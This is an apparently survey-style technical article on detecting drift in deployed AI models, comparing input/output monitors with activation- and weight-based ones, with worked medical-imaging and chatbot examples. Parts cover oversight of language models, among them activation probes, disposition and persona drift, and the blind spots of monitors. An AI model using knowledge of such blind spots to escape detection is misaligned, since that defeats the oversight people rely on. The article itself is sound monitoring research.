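# Whether drift monitoring can work from inputs and outputs alone or needs instruments inside the model

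## What drifts, and what a monitor can read

Drift monitoring means checking whether an AI system in use still works the way it did when its developers tested it. Drift is a change over time in the system's data, task or behaviour, relative to a fixed reference. The practice grew out of ordinary software monitoring and remains unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists drift detection and the lack of agreed baselines for measuring change among the barriers that practitioners still face.

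Black-box monitoring uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box monitoring also uses the numbers inside the model. The company that built a model can usually do both, but its customers and regulators mostly have only the inputs and outputs. How much this limits their ability to detect drift depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of drift

Suppose a hospital runs a model f on chest X-rays. For each image x, the model outputs f(x), an estimate of the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The true answer y is whether the patient has it. P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of pneumonia given an image. The subscript "ref" marks the same quantities in a reference period, such as the months of data on which the vendor tested the model. The definitions of data drift and concept drift here follow the documentation of Alibi Detect, an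 open-source library for detecting drift.

*Data drift* is a change in the inputs while the model stays the same (P(x) ≠ P_ref(x)). It has two main forms. In *covariate shift*, the images change but their meaning does not (P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same), for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to serve an older population. In *label shift*, the disease becomes more or less common, but the X-rays of sick patients look the same as before (P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same). The usual example is a pneumonia outbreak.

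Label shift can also change P(y|x). Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients show a certain shadow on the X-ray. If 5% of all patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 30% chance of having the disease. If an outbreak raises that share to 20%, the chance rises to 67%, even though the disease looks no different on the X-ray. A frozen model that learned the old figure now underestimates the risk.

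*Concept drift* is a change in the correct answer for given inputs, so that P(y|x) ≠ P_ref(y|x). This formula also covers the outbreak, so the categories overlap. Pure concept drift, in which P(x) does not change at all, is the hard case for a monitor. For example, if radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the model receives the same images and gives the same answers, but some of those answers are now wrong.

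All of this also applies to a chat assistant. The input x is a prompt, but the system draws its response r at random from a distribution f(r|x), so the same prompt can produce different responses on different days even when nothing has drifted. Users starting to write in another language would be data drift, and a change in tax law that makes last year's correct reply wrong would be concept drift.

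*Model change* is a change in f itself or in how it is run (f_t ≠ f_ref). The cause may be fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), a provider's update or a new serving setting, and customers aren't always told. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that a provider may silently update or retire a model between an incident and its investigation, so that the system that caused the harm no longer exists. A model change that alters a language model's stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting correction, is called *disposition drift*. A model's internals can also change without visibly affecting its outputs on any input anyone has tried, which is much of the reason for wanting to look inside.

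The fourth kind of drift happens *within one long conversation*. The model doesn't change, but the context c, which is everything in the conversation so far, grows. After t turns, the distribution f(r|c_t, x) differs from f(r|c_0, x) for the same question x. A new conversation starts again from c_0. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses the common name, persona drift, for a gradual move away from the personality the provider specified, and cites earlier work that found it within eight rounds of a model talking to itself.

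Researchers have measured this kind of drift from both outside and inside the model. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured it from outside in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents. They copied a session's state at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. They gave one session to 23 models, and 17 showed a gap of at least 0.30 points. The gap was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Text from an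 unrelated session had about as much effect, so the gap reflects real working content in general rather than the history of one session.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside three open models. They took the models' average internal activity over ordinary answers and subtracted the average over answers given while playing other characters. The result is a direction that tracks how assistant-like a response is. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved the models away from the assistant end. Coding conversations kept them near it, which seems to conflict with the drift that Ding and colleagues found after coding sessions. Both findings may be right, because Lu and colleagues measured during the coding conversation, whereas Ding and colleagues changed the subject and, in many of their questions, asked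 the model about itself.

### From inputs to weights

A neural network's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers its layers compute from each input on the way to an output. An *embedding* is a list of activations that summarizes an input, so that similar inputs have similar lists. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack.

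Access then forms a ladder, in which each rung normally includes the ones above it in the table.

| What the monitor reads | For the X-ray model | For the chat assistant | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Images from the scanner | Prompts | The hospital or firm using the model |
| Inputs and final outputs | "Pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" | The text of the response | The same, and outside testers |
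| Output probabilities | "Pneumonia: 0.83" | The probability of each word or word fragment | Customers, if the provider shows them |
| Activations | For instance, the 1,024 numbers before the last layer | Thousands of numbers per word fragment, at every layer | The provider |
| Weights | The whole network, to copy or compare with an older version | The same | The provider |

For a model with openly published weights the last column collapses, since anyone who runs it has every rung.

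Providers have a reason to restrict even intermediate access, such as access to output probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as "typical of most current third-party evaluations".

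Papers use "grey-box" in two ways. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use it for limited access to a model's inner workings, which can include some activations, and Charnock and colleagues follow them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for a firm that holds the logs, prompts and records of tool use around a model but nothing from inside it. Under the first definition, that firm has only black-box access. "Partial access" is a safer term for the middle level, where a monitor sees more than the final answer, such as output probabilities, but no internals.

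A monitor can also use a neural network without reading the internals of the model it monitors. Drift tests work poorly on raw text, so Alibi Detect's documentation recommends passing the text through a separate language model, such as the freely available BERT, and testing the embeddings for drift. These embeddings come from BERT's internals, not the assistant's, so a firm that keeps its customers' prompts can run the tests without asking the provider for anything.

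### True labels

Access to true labels, the y in the formulas, is separate from the ladder of access to the model. A hospital that can't see the model's internals may still learn, weeks later, which patients had pneumonia, and can then count the model's errors directly. The vendor may hold every weight and never learn the diagnoses. When radiologists change their definition of pneumonia, the change appears in the hospital's records but not in the model's activations, because a frozen model computes those from the image alone.

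Monitors often lack labels. Rao and colleagues quote a description of labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) write in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that a hospital diagnosis can take days, weeks or months to arrive, and that paying experts to label images may cost too much. Software that extracts labels from doctors' notes is cheaper, but the notes can drift too.

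Documentation is another resource outside the ladder of access levels. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access, and it covers training methods, data, code and deployment details. It can be better than any measurement for identifying a model change. If the provider publishes a dated notice that it replaced the model, and the notice is complete and true, a monitor can learn of the change without running the thousands of test prompts that might otherwise be needed.

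### Live instruments and replays

There are two ways to obtain activations, and they call for different arrangements.

A *live instrument* reads activations as the deployed model computes them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system in which a probe turns the activations at one middle layer into a score for each token (a word or word fragment). If the score passes a threshold, the system can step in before the model continues. The probe reuses numbers that the model has to compute anyway, and running it cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the same text. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also score tokens as they arrive. Only whoever runs the model can install a live instrument.

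In a *replay*, someone feeds a saved transcript through a copy of the model's weights and reads the resulting activations. In a standard language model, chance enters only through the choice of each next token, so a complete transcript and the same weights should produce nearly the same activations. But the transcript may lack hidden instructions or documents that the model received, and the copy may be the wrong version. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a replay may also depend on preprocessing, inference settings, random seed and the routing of requests between models. They rank activations as the most short-lived evidence an AI system produces, since the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. If no instrument was in place to record them, replay is usually the only option left.

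*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compared monitors trained on the computation that produced a behaviour with monitors trained on other runs of the same model that shared visible features of the transcript. The monitors trained on other runs kept most of the performance. Using the original computation gave a modest but consistent gain, and could give a larger one when rewording the input changed what the model did. A faithful replay is better evidence than those other runs, so monitors that use one would probably lose less.

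### From a reading to an alarm

Drift monitors work in much the same way whatever they read. A monitor compares a recent sample of data or behaviour with a past sample, called the *reference window*. It computes a *statistic*, a single number for how far apart the two samples are, and raises an *alarm* if that number passes a *threshold*.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, ran this loop on two chest X-ray models, with 200 reference images and 200 new ones. To estimate how large a difference chance would produce, they pooled the 400 readings, split them at random into two groups of 200, and recomputed the statistic, repeating this 999 times. If b of those random splits gave a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value was (1 + b)/1,000. They counted a p-value under 0.05 as an alarm.

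A *false alarm* is an alarm when nothing has drifted. The threshold sets the false alarm rate, which is 5% here. When Badea and colleagues compared unaltered images with one another, one or two windows in 30 set off the alarm, about as expected. At a 5% rate, a hospital that runs the test weekly should expect two or three false alarms a year. A *miss* is drift that sets off no alarm. *Statistical power* is the probability of detecting drift of a given size, and the *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest drift that a test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

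A monitor's statistical power to detect drift depends heavily on the amount of data. Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients among their X-rays. The p-value never fell below 0.1 with samples of 500 images, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic may need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of stability unless someone has worked out what the monitor could have detected.

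Many studies summarise a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kore and colleagues use AUROC instead to grade the X-ray model's diagnoses. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold or on how rare the positives are. Suppose that a probe catches 90% of harmful conversations, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and meets one harmful conversation in 10,000. It will produce about 111 false alarms for every harmful conversation it catches, yet its AUROC could still be excellent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor that scored 0.998 without necessarily identifying malicious content, and another that scored 0.94 but could make an AI agent less successful when its alarms triggered interventions. It also notes that activation monitors can become outdated after a model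 update, which is a problem if they are meant to detect changes in the model.

### When inputs and outputs suffice

Inputs and outputs suffice for monitoring a given drift if the best available monitor that reads only them has about as much power to detect it as the best one that also reads activations or weights. This comparison holds fixed the kind and size of drift, the amount of data and the false-alarm rate.

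The answer also depends on what the investigator can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider can examine the weights and the training data. The firm has its logs and prompts, and the regulator has little more than the harmful outputs. The regulator can't use a method that needs activations unless the provider cooperates, so it may have to rely on a less effective one.

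Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Badea and colleagues altered the activations of their X-ray models six times, each time leaving all 18 outputs the same to about 13 decimal places. The monitor that read activations raised an alarm every time, and the monitor that read outputs never did. Those six alarms are correct if the goal is to detect any change inside the model, but false for a hospital that cares only about diagnoses.

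## Drift detectors and the access each one needs

A drift detector applies a statistical test to a set of numbers, and the access it needs depends mostly on which numbers it uses. The same test can run on inputs such as patients' ages, on outputs such as a model's confidence scores, or on the model's activations, and only the activations require access to the inside of the model.

Most of the tests are old but still in use. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compares fifteen detectors, the newest from 2020. Several are available in River, an open-source Python library for streaming data.

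### Counting errors

The most direct detectors count the model's mistakes, which takes true labels but nothing from inside the model.

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After i cases, p_i is the share that the model got wrong, and s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i) is the standard deviation of that share, a measure of how far chance alone would move it. DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, and a drift alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min. The cases between the warning and the alarm then become training data for a new model.

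Suppose the X-ray model was wrong on 100 of its first 1,000 patients, and this was its lowest error rate. Then p_min is 0.10 and s_min is about 0.0095. If the error rate now doubles to 20% and the errors are evenly spaced, the warning comes after about 105 more patients and the alarm after about 240. If the error rate instead doubles after 10,000 patients, the alarm takes about 640 more, because p_i averages over the model's whole history, so new mistakes change it more slowly when that history is long. RDDM, a variant from 2017, reduces this delay by discarding outdated cases.

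ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced, has no fixed window at all. It keeps a list W of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two average error rates differ by more than a threshold ε, it raises an alarm and shrinks the window; otherwise the window grows. The threshold is

ε = √( ln(4|W|/δ) / 2m ), with 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new,

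where |W| is the length of the list, n_old and n_new are the lengths of the two parts, and a smaller δ means fewer false alarms. With 1,000 patients in each part and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.11, so an error rate of 10% would have to reach 21% to set off the alarm. That is a cautious threshold. In return, Bifet and Gavaldà could prove limits on the rates of both false alarms and misses.

The main obstacle to counting errors is the cost of labels. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) calculates the cost for a hate-speech classifier that processes 500 million tweets a day. Labelling 0.5% of them through a crowdsourcing site would cost $50,000 and occupy about 350 workers every day. The problem is worse for a chat assistant, because someone has to judge whether each free-text reply was right.

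### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A hospital without labels can check whether this month's patients resemble last year's. For a single numerical feature, such as age, the usual tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every age a, it compares the share of patients aged a or younger in the two samples, and its statistic D is the largest gap. If 50% of last year's patients were 60 or younger but only 35% of this month's are, D is at least 0.15.

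KSWIN, a 2020 detector included in River, applies this test to sliding windows and raises an alarm when D exceeds √(−ln α / n), where α is the significance level and n is the number of cases in each window. With α = 0.05 and n = 300, the limit is 0.10, so the change in ages would set off the alarm. Khan and Sadaoui describe KSWIN as a test on a model's errors, which requires labels, but it works just as well on inputs alone, without labels. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites a model of transport systems whose developers run KSWIN on inputs to decide when to update the model.

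The KS test works poorly on many features at once. The standard workaround is to test each feature separately and divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 20 features and a significance level of 0.05, each p-value has to fall below 0.0025. This still misses changes in how features combine. If the older patients used to be mostly women and are now mostly men, but the overall age distribution and the overall sex ratio stay the same, no single-feature test can detect the change.

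Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It starts from a similarity score between two cases, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The number σ sets how quickly it falls. The statistic is then

MMD² = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

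If both samples come from the same distribution, old cases resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, so the result is close to zero. The monitor can set a threshold with random splits, as Badea and colleagues did for their X-ray readings.

This takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size and every random split repeats them. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids the random splits. It divides the training data, the reference data and the new data into small batches, measures how far each training batch is from a reference batch and from a new batch, and applies an ordinary paired t-test to the differences. By the paper's formulas, using 50 batches takes on the order of 50,000 times less computation than 1,000 random splits of the full sample.

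Another option is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guessing. If it sorts 200 held-out images, half old and half new, and gets 120 right, the inputs have probably drifted, because guessing would do that well only about 0.3% of the time. The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), one of the fifteen methods that Khan and Sadaoui compared, works this way and raises an alarm when the classifier's AUROC passes a set threshold. This approach needs no labels other than dates. The classifier can also help explain an alarm. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a tool that checks which features the classifier relied on, and so which ones changed most.

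None of these tests involves the deployed model, so they can't detect a model change. They also can't detect pure concept drift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs stay the same. Tan and colleagues state that without labels, a monitor can detect a change in the correct answers only if the inputs change too. Input tests also raise alarms over changes that don't affect the model's accuracy.

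### Outputs without new labels

Under label shift, a classifier's answers alone provide much of the information needed to monitor drift. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) started from the fact that under label shift the mix of sick and healthy patients changes, but the X-rays within each group look the same as before. A frozen model therefore keeps flagging the same fraction of each group, so only a change in the mix can change the overall flag rate.

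Take a classifier that flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives. If a share π of patients is positive, its flag rate is

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.7π.

The model flagged 41% of patients in the reference period, so π was 0.21/0.7, or 30%. It now flags 55%, so π must be 0.35/0.7, or 50%. The hospital has learned, without any new diagnoses, that the disease became much more common.

The calculation still needs old diagnoses, because the 90% and 20% come from labelled reference data. It also assumes that label shift is the only change. Suppose instead that 30% of patients are still positive, but a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier, so the classifier flags 40% of negatives. The flag rate is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, which is also 55%, so the flag rate alone can't distinguish an outbreak from a badly adjusted scanner.

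With more classes, the single equation becomes a system with one equation for each possible answer. The system has a unique solution if the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each answer to each true class, is invertible. For two classes, this means the model flags positives and negatives at different rates. Lipton and colleagues proved that under these conditions the mix of answers changes if and only if the mix of true classes does. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can therefore run an ordinary two-sample test on the answers, as their method, black-box shift detection, does. They later learned that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of their estimator in 1966.

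The method works with an inaccurate classifier, but the estimate is much noisier. With 1,000 new patients, a 55% flag rate varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance. Dividing by 0.7 turns that into 2.2 points of uncertainty about π. If the classifier flags 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, the divisor is only 0.1, and the uncertainty grows to 16 points.

This method needs only the model's final answers, but probabilities can help because the probability of an answer may change even when the model almost never gives that answer. Guan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray monitor that applies MMD to the model's probabilities for 14 diseases.

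Output tests can also detect a model change if the monitor holds the inputs fixed. Suppose a firm sends a chat assistant the same 500 prompts every week. If the distribution of answers changes, the prompts can't be the reason, so either the model or the way the provider runs it has changed.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Sethi and Kantardzic wanted a detector that ignores harmless changes in the inputs. To show the problem, they moved points in a simple artificial dataset by the same amount in opposite directions. Moving them away from the classifier's decision boundary caused no new errors, while moving them towards it raised the error rate by 5 percentage points. A standard measure of distance between the old and new inputs was 0.58 in both cases.

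Their detector, MD3, tracks *margin density*, the share of cases on which the classifier is unsure. For a model that gives probabilities, a case might count as unsure if the probability of pneumonia lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The monitor updates a running average after each case:

MD_t = λ·MD_(t−1) + (1 − λ)·S_t,

where S_t is 1 for an unsure case and 0 otherwise. With λ = 499/500, each new case gets a weight of 1/500. MD3 suspects drift when MD_t differs from its reference value by more than a chosen number of standard deviations (the experiments used two). Only then does it request labels for the next batch of cases, and it confirms the drift only if accuracy has also fallen. A stable system therefore costs almost nothing in labels.

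MD3 needs the model's probabilities or each case's distance from the decision boundary. For classifiers that return only a final answer, Sethi and Kantardzic trained 20 decision trees, each on a random half of the features, and counted a case as uncertain when the trees disagreed. In their experiments, the trees only detected drift, and a separate model made the predictions. A hospital with its own labelled training data could do the same for a vendor's model that returns only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". However, this would measure the uncertainty of the hospital's trees, which may differ from that of the vendor's model.

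MD3 misses drift that makes a model confidently wrong. When Sethi and Kantardzic shifted all features of their artificial data at once, the error rate rose by 50 points but the margin density hardly changed.

A monitor can also use probabilities to estimate accuracy directly. If a model is *calibrated*, 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out positive, and its average confidence in its own answers estimates its accuracy. For three patients with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the expected number of correct answers is 2.3 out of 3, or 77%. This method needs probabilities for the new cases and labels for old ones, to check the calibration.

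Drift often breaks calibration. In the earlier outbreak example, a frozen model would output "no pneumonia" with 70% confidence for patients with the shadow on their X-rays, but it would be right only 33% of the time. Guan and colleagues cite a study of kidney-injury models over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their probabilities became less and less accurate. A confidence-based estimate is therefore most useful when the new cases are harder but the model's probabilities are still calibrated.

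### Embeddings, from the model or from elsewhere

Raw images and text have too many dimensions for most of these tests, so monitors often compare embeddings instead. DriftLens, which Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *DriftLens*, built into a free tool for text and image classifiers, is a clear example. It passes a reference dataset through the monitored model, collects the embeddings, and summarises them by their mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how each number varies and how the numbers vary together. It does the same for each new window of data. The Fréchet distance d between the two summaries is given by

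d² = ‖μ_ref − μ_new‖² + Tr(Σ_ref + Σ_new − 2(Σ_ref Σ_new)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the embedding were a single number, this would reduce to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

To set a threshold, DriftLens draws many windows from data known to be free of drift, computes each window's distance from the reference data, and takes the largest distance. A covariance matrix for 1,024 numbers has more than half a million distinct entries, and a window of a few hundred images estimates them badly, which inflates the distance even when nothing has drifted. The windows used to set the threshold have to be the same size as the new ones so that this error inflates the threshold too.

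DriftLens also computes a separate distance for each predicted label, which helps locate the drift. In one of the tool's preset experiments, a news classifier trained on the topics World, Business and Sport receives articles about science and technology, which it has to file under one of those three topics. In the example Greco and colleagues show, World moves furthest from its reference and Sport hardly moves.

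As in the earlier example with BERT, the embeddings don't have to come from the monitored model. The tool accepts uploaded embeddings from any encoder, along with the predicted labels. Guan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray monitor that takes its embeddings from an autoencoder, a separate network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) describes a method that trains an encoder on the data stream itself, without labels. According to Chen and colleagues, a recent system for predicting when tyres will wear out uses this method to decide when to update its model.

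The source of the embeddings affects what an alarm means. A classifier's own embeddings tend to keep what helps with its task and discard the rest, so a shift in them is more likely to affect the answers. An outside encoder may react to a new hospital logo in the corner of every X-ray, or miss a fine texture that the classifier relies on. But an outside encoder stays the same when the vendor updates the classifier, so the hospital can keep using its old reference data. The classifier's own embeddings may change after such an update even if the patient population doesn't. This makes them useful for detecting a model change on fixed inputs, but it also makes data drift harder to detect.

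### Directions in activation space

A test on whole embeddings checks for change of any kind. To track one trait, a monitor can project each activation vector h onto a trait direction v of length 1 and keep only the number v·h. The assistant axis that Lu and colleagues measured is one such direction.

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), the activations h = (2, 1) give a reading of 2.0. Moving the activations by (0.6, 0.8) raises the reading to 3.0, but moving them the same distance in a perpendicular direction, by (0.8, −0.6), leaves it at 2.0.

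Reducing thousands of numbers to one makes small changes along the direction much easier to detect. The monitor can compare the average reading in two windows with a two-sample test, or feed the readings to ADWIN or a KS test. With 200 independent readings per window, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the smallest change in the average that the two-sample test can detect is about 0.28 standard deviations. A change perpendicular to the direction doesn't affect the reading, however large it is, so the monitor can only track traits chosen in advance.

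A monitor that tracks a trait along a direction in the model's activations needs those activations recorded live or by replaying conversations through the model. Someone with access to the internals must first find the direction. Lu and colleagues found that the readings also depend on the conversation, so a change in what users talk about can look like a change in the model. Running the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts removes this ambiguity, but the old direction may no longer correspond to the same trait after fine-tuning.

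### Weights and gradients

Someone who holds two versions of a model can compare the weights directly. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, is enough to show whether any weight has changed, but not whether the change matters. Comparing weights can't detect data drift or concept drift, because neither changes a frozen model's weights. It also misses changes outside the weights, such as new hidden instructions or a different serving setting.

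Even fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the model effectively runs on W + BA. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 (their shared inner dimension) have about 65,000 in total. B and A are often stored in a separate file, so a monitor that checks only the original weight file would miss the change.

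A model's *loss* on a case measures how wrong the model was, and the gradient shows how that loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Computing the gradient requires the true label. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) used gradients to detect concept drift and pointed out that this can work even when the error rate doesn't change.

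Suppose a model gives every patient a 30% chance of pneumonia, which is correct for both younger and older patients, and the two groups are the same size. The model always answers "no pneumonia" and is wrong in 30% of cases. Then the true rate falls to 20% among younger patients and rises to 40% among older ones. The model is still wrong in 30% of cases, so DDM has nothing to detect. But if the model is a logistic regression with one weight for each age group, the average gradient moves from 0 to +0.05 for the younger group's weight and to −0.05 for the older group's. The gradient also shows which part of the model is out of date.

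Chen and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks that help to control a physical process, including a simulated form of metal 3D printing. They compute the gradient for each new observation and keep a running average z_t. Their statistic is T² = (z_t − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z_t − s̄), where s̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the gradients in a reference period. It measures how far the average has moved relative to its normal variation. They raise an alarm when T² exceeds a limit estimated from separate data. To keep the calculation manageable, they monitor only the network's last layer and ignore correlations between the gradient's components. Data drift can also set off the alarm if it takes the model into situations where it predicts poorly.

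This method may not need deep access to the model, even though it uses gradients. Chen and colleagues' network had no suitable last layer, so they added one that passes its input through unchanged. The gradient for such a layer depends only on the network's output and the true value. A customer who receives numerical predictions and later learns the true values could therefore compute the gradient without seeing the weights. For an ordinary last layer, the customer would also need the activations that feed into it.

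### Access requirements compared

In the table, "old labels" are true labels from the reference period, and "new labels" are true labels for the cases under test.

| Family | Access needed | Drift it can detect | Drift it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error counts (DDM, ADWIN) | Final answers and new labels | Any drift that raises the error rate, including concept drift | Drift that leaves the overall error rate unchanged |
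| Input tests (KS, MMD, old-versus-new classifier) | Inputs | Data drift | Pure concept drift; model change |
| Black-box shift detection | Final answers; old labels to estimate the size of the shift | Label shift; model change, if the inputs are fixed | Pure concept drift; any drift that leaves the mix of answers unchanged |
| Margin density (MD3) | Probabilities or distances from the boundary, or a separate ensemble; some new labels to confirm an alarm | Data drift near the decision boundary | Pure concept drift; data drift that makes the model confidently wrong |
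| Accuracy estimated from confidence | Probabilities and old labels | Data drift that makes a calibrated model less sure | Concept drift and any other drift that breaks calibration without lowering confidence |
| Embeddings from the monitored model (DriftLens) | Activations | Data drift in features the model computes; model change, if the inputs are fixed | Pure concept drift; input changes that the model discards |
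| Embeddings from an outside encoder | Inputs | Data drift in features the encoder captures | Pure concept drift; model change |
| Trait directions | Activations, and internal access to find the direction | Disposition drift and drift within a conversation, along the chosen direction | Pure concept drift; changes perpendicular to the direction |
| Weight comparison | All weights of both versions, including any added by LoRA | Model change that alters the weights | Data drift; concept drift; changed instructions or serving settings |
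| Loss gradients | New labels, outputs and usually the last layer's activations | Concept drift, sometimes even at a constant error rate | Drift that leaves the average gradient unchanged |

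## Theory of what inputs and outputs can reveal

A frozen model computes its activations from its inputs, so the activations can't hold any evidence of data drift that the inputs lack. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, the basic result in information theory that processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else. Activations may still make the drift easier to find. The argument doesn't cover a changed model, because its activations depend on the new weights as well as on the inputs.

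### Data drift in a frozen model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence of drift the data contains. If P is the reference distribution and Q is the new one,

D(Q‖P) = the average, over new cases x, of ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

D is zero if nothing has changed. Otherwise, each new case adds an average of D to the natural logarithm of the odds that the data comes from Q rather than P. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes about 3/D cases, because ln 20 is about 3.

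Now let A be any quantity that a monitor computes from an input, such as an activation vector or a confidence score. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the evidence in two:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_A‖P_A) + the average, over new cases, of D(Q_a‖P_a).

Q_A and P_A are the new and old distributions of A, and Q_a and P_a are the new and old distributions of the inputs for which A has the value a. D(Q_A‖P_A) is the evidence that A keeps, and the rest is the evidence that A loses. The lost part is never negative, so A can't contain more evidence than the inputs do. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) uses this decomposition to work out which shifts a given drift monitor can't detect.

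Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays show a certain shadow and, independently, half come from a new scanner. Later, 60% show the shadow and 80% come from the new scanner. D for the images is then 0.213, so it takes about 14 images to reach odds of 20 to 1 that something has changed. If the network's activations reflect the shadow but not the scanner, D for the activations is only 0.020, and reaching the same odds takes about 149 images. The slower detection may not matter to the hospital, because if the scanner doesn't affect the activations, it can't affect the diagnosis either.

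The loss can also be total. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and monitored its confidence in its answers. The monitor placed repeated bets that the confidence scores had changed, so its winnings would grow if they had. When handwritten letters replaced the digits, the winnings grew exponentially. Hallberg Szabadváry then replaced each digit with one of the five letter images whose confidence scores were closest to that digit's. The winnings now looked just as they had for digits, although every image was a letter, which anyone looking at the images would have noticed at once.

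The same argument applies to a chat assistant if the monitor has the complete transcript, because replaying the transcript through the model can recover the activations. If the transcript leaves out hidden instructions, the activations may hold evidence about them that the monitor cannot get any other way.

A monitor can benefit from this only if it keeps the inputs. If privacy rules force a hospital to delete its X-rays, saving the model's activations would usually preserve much more evidence of drift than saving only its answers, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

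### How activations can make drift easier to find

The data-processing inequality assumes a monitor with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. Anyone with infinite computation could decrypt it, so decryption adds no information in the classical sense, but it does create usable information for an observer with an ordinary computer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues more generally that deterministic processing can help a computationally limited observer learn more from data.

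A trained network can do something similar for X-rays by turning a subtle pattern across a million pixels into a large change in a few activations. But a hospital with a good outside encoder may get most of this benefit without access to the model.

The benefit of knowing the direction of drift is easiest to calculate for a shift in an average. Suppose each reading is a list of d independent numbers that follow a bell curve, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference period, and drift moves the list's mean vector by a distance δ. A monitor that doesn't know the direction of the shift needs on the order of √d/δ² readings to detect it, while one that does needs on the order of 1/δ².

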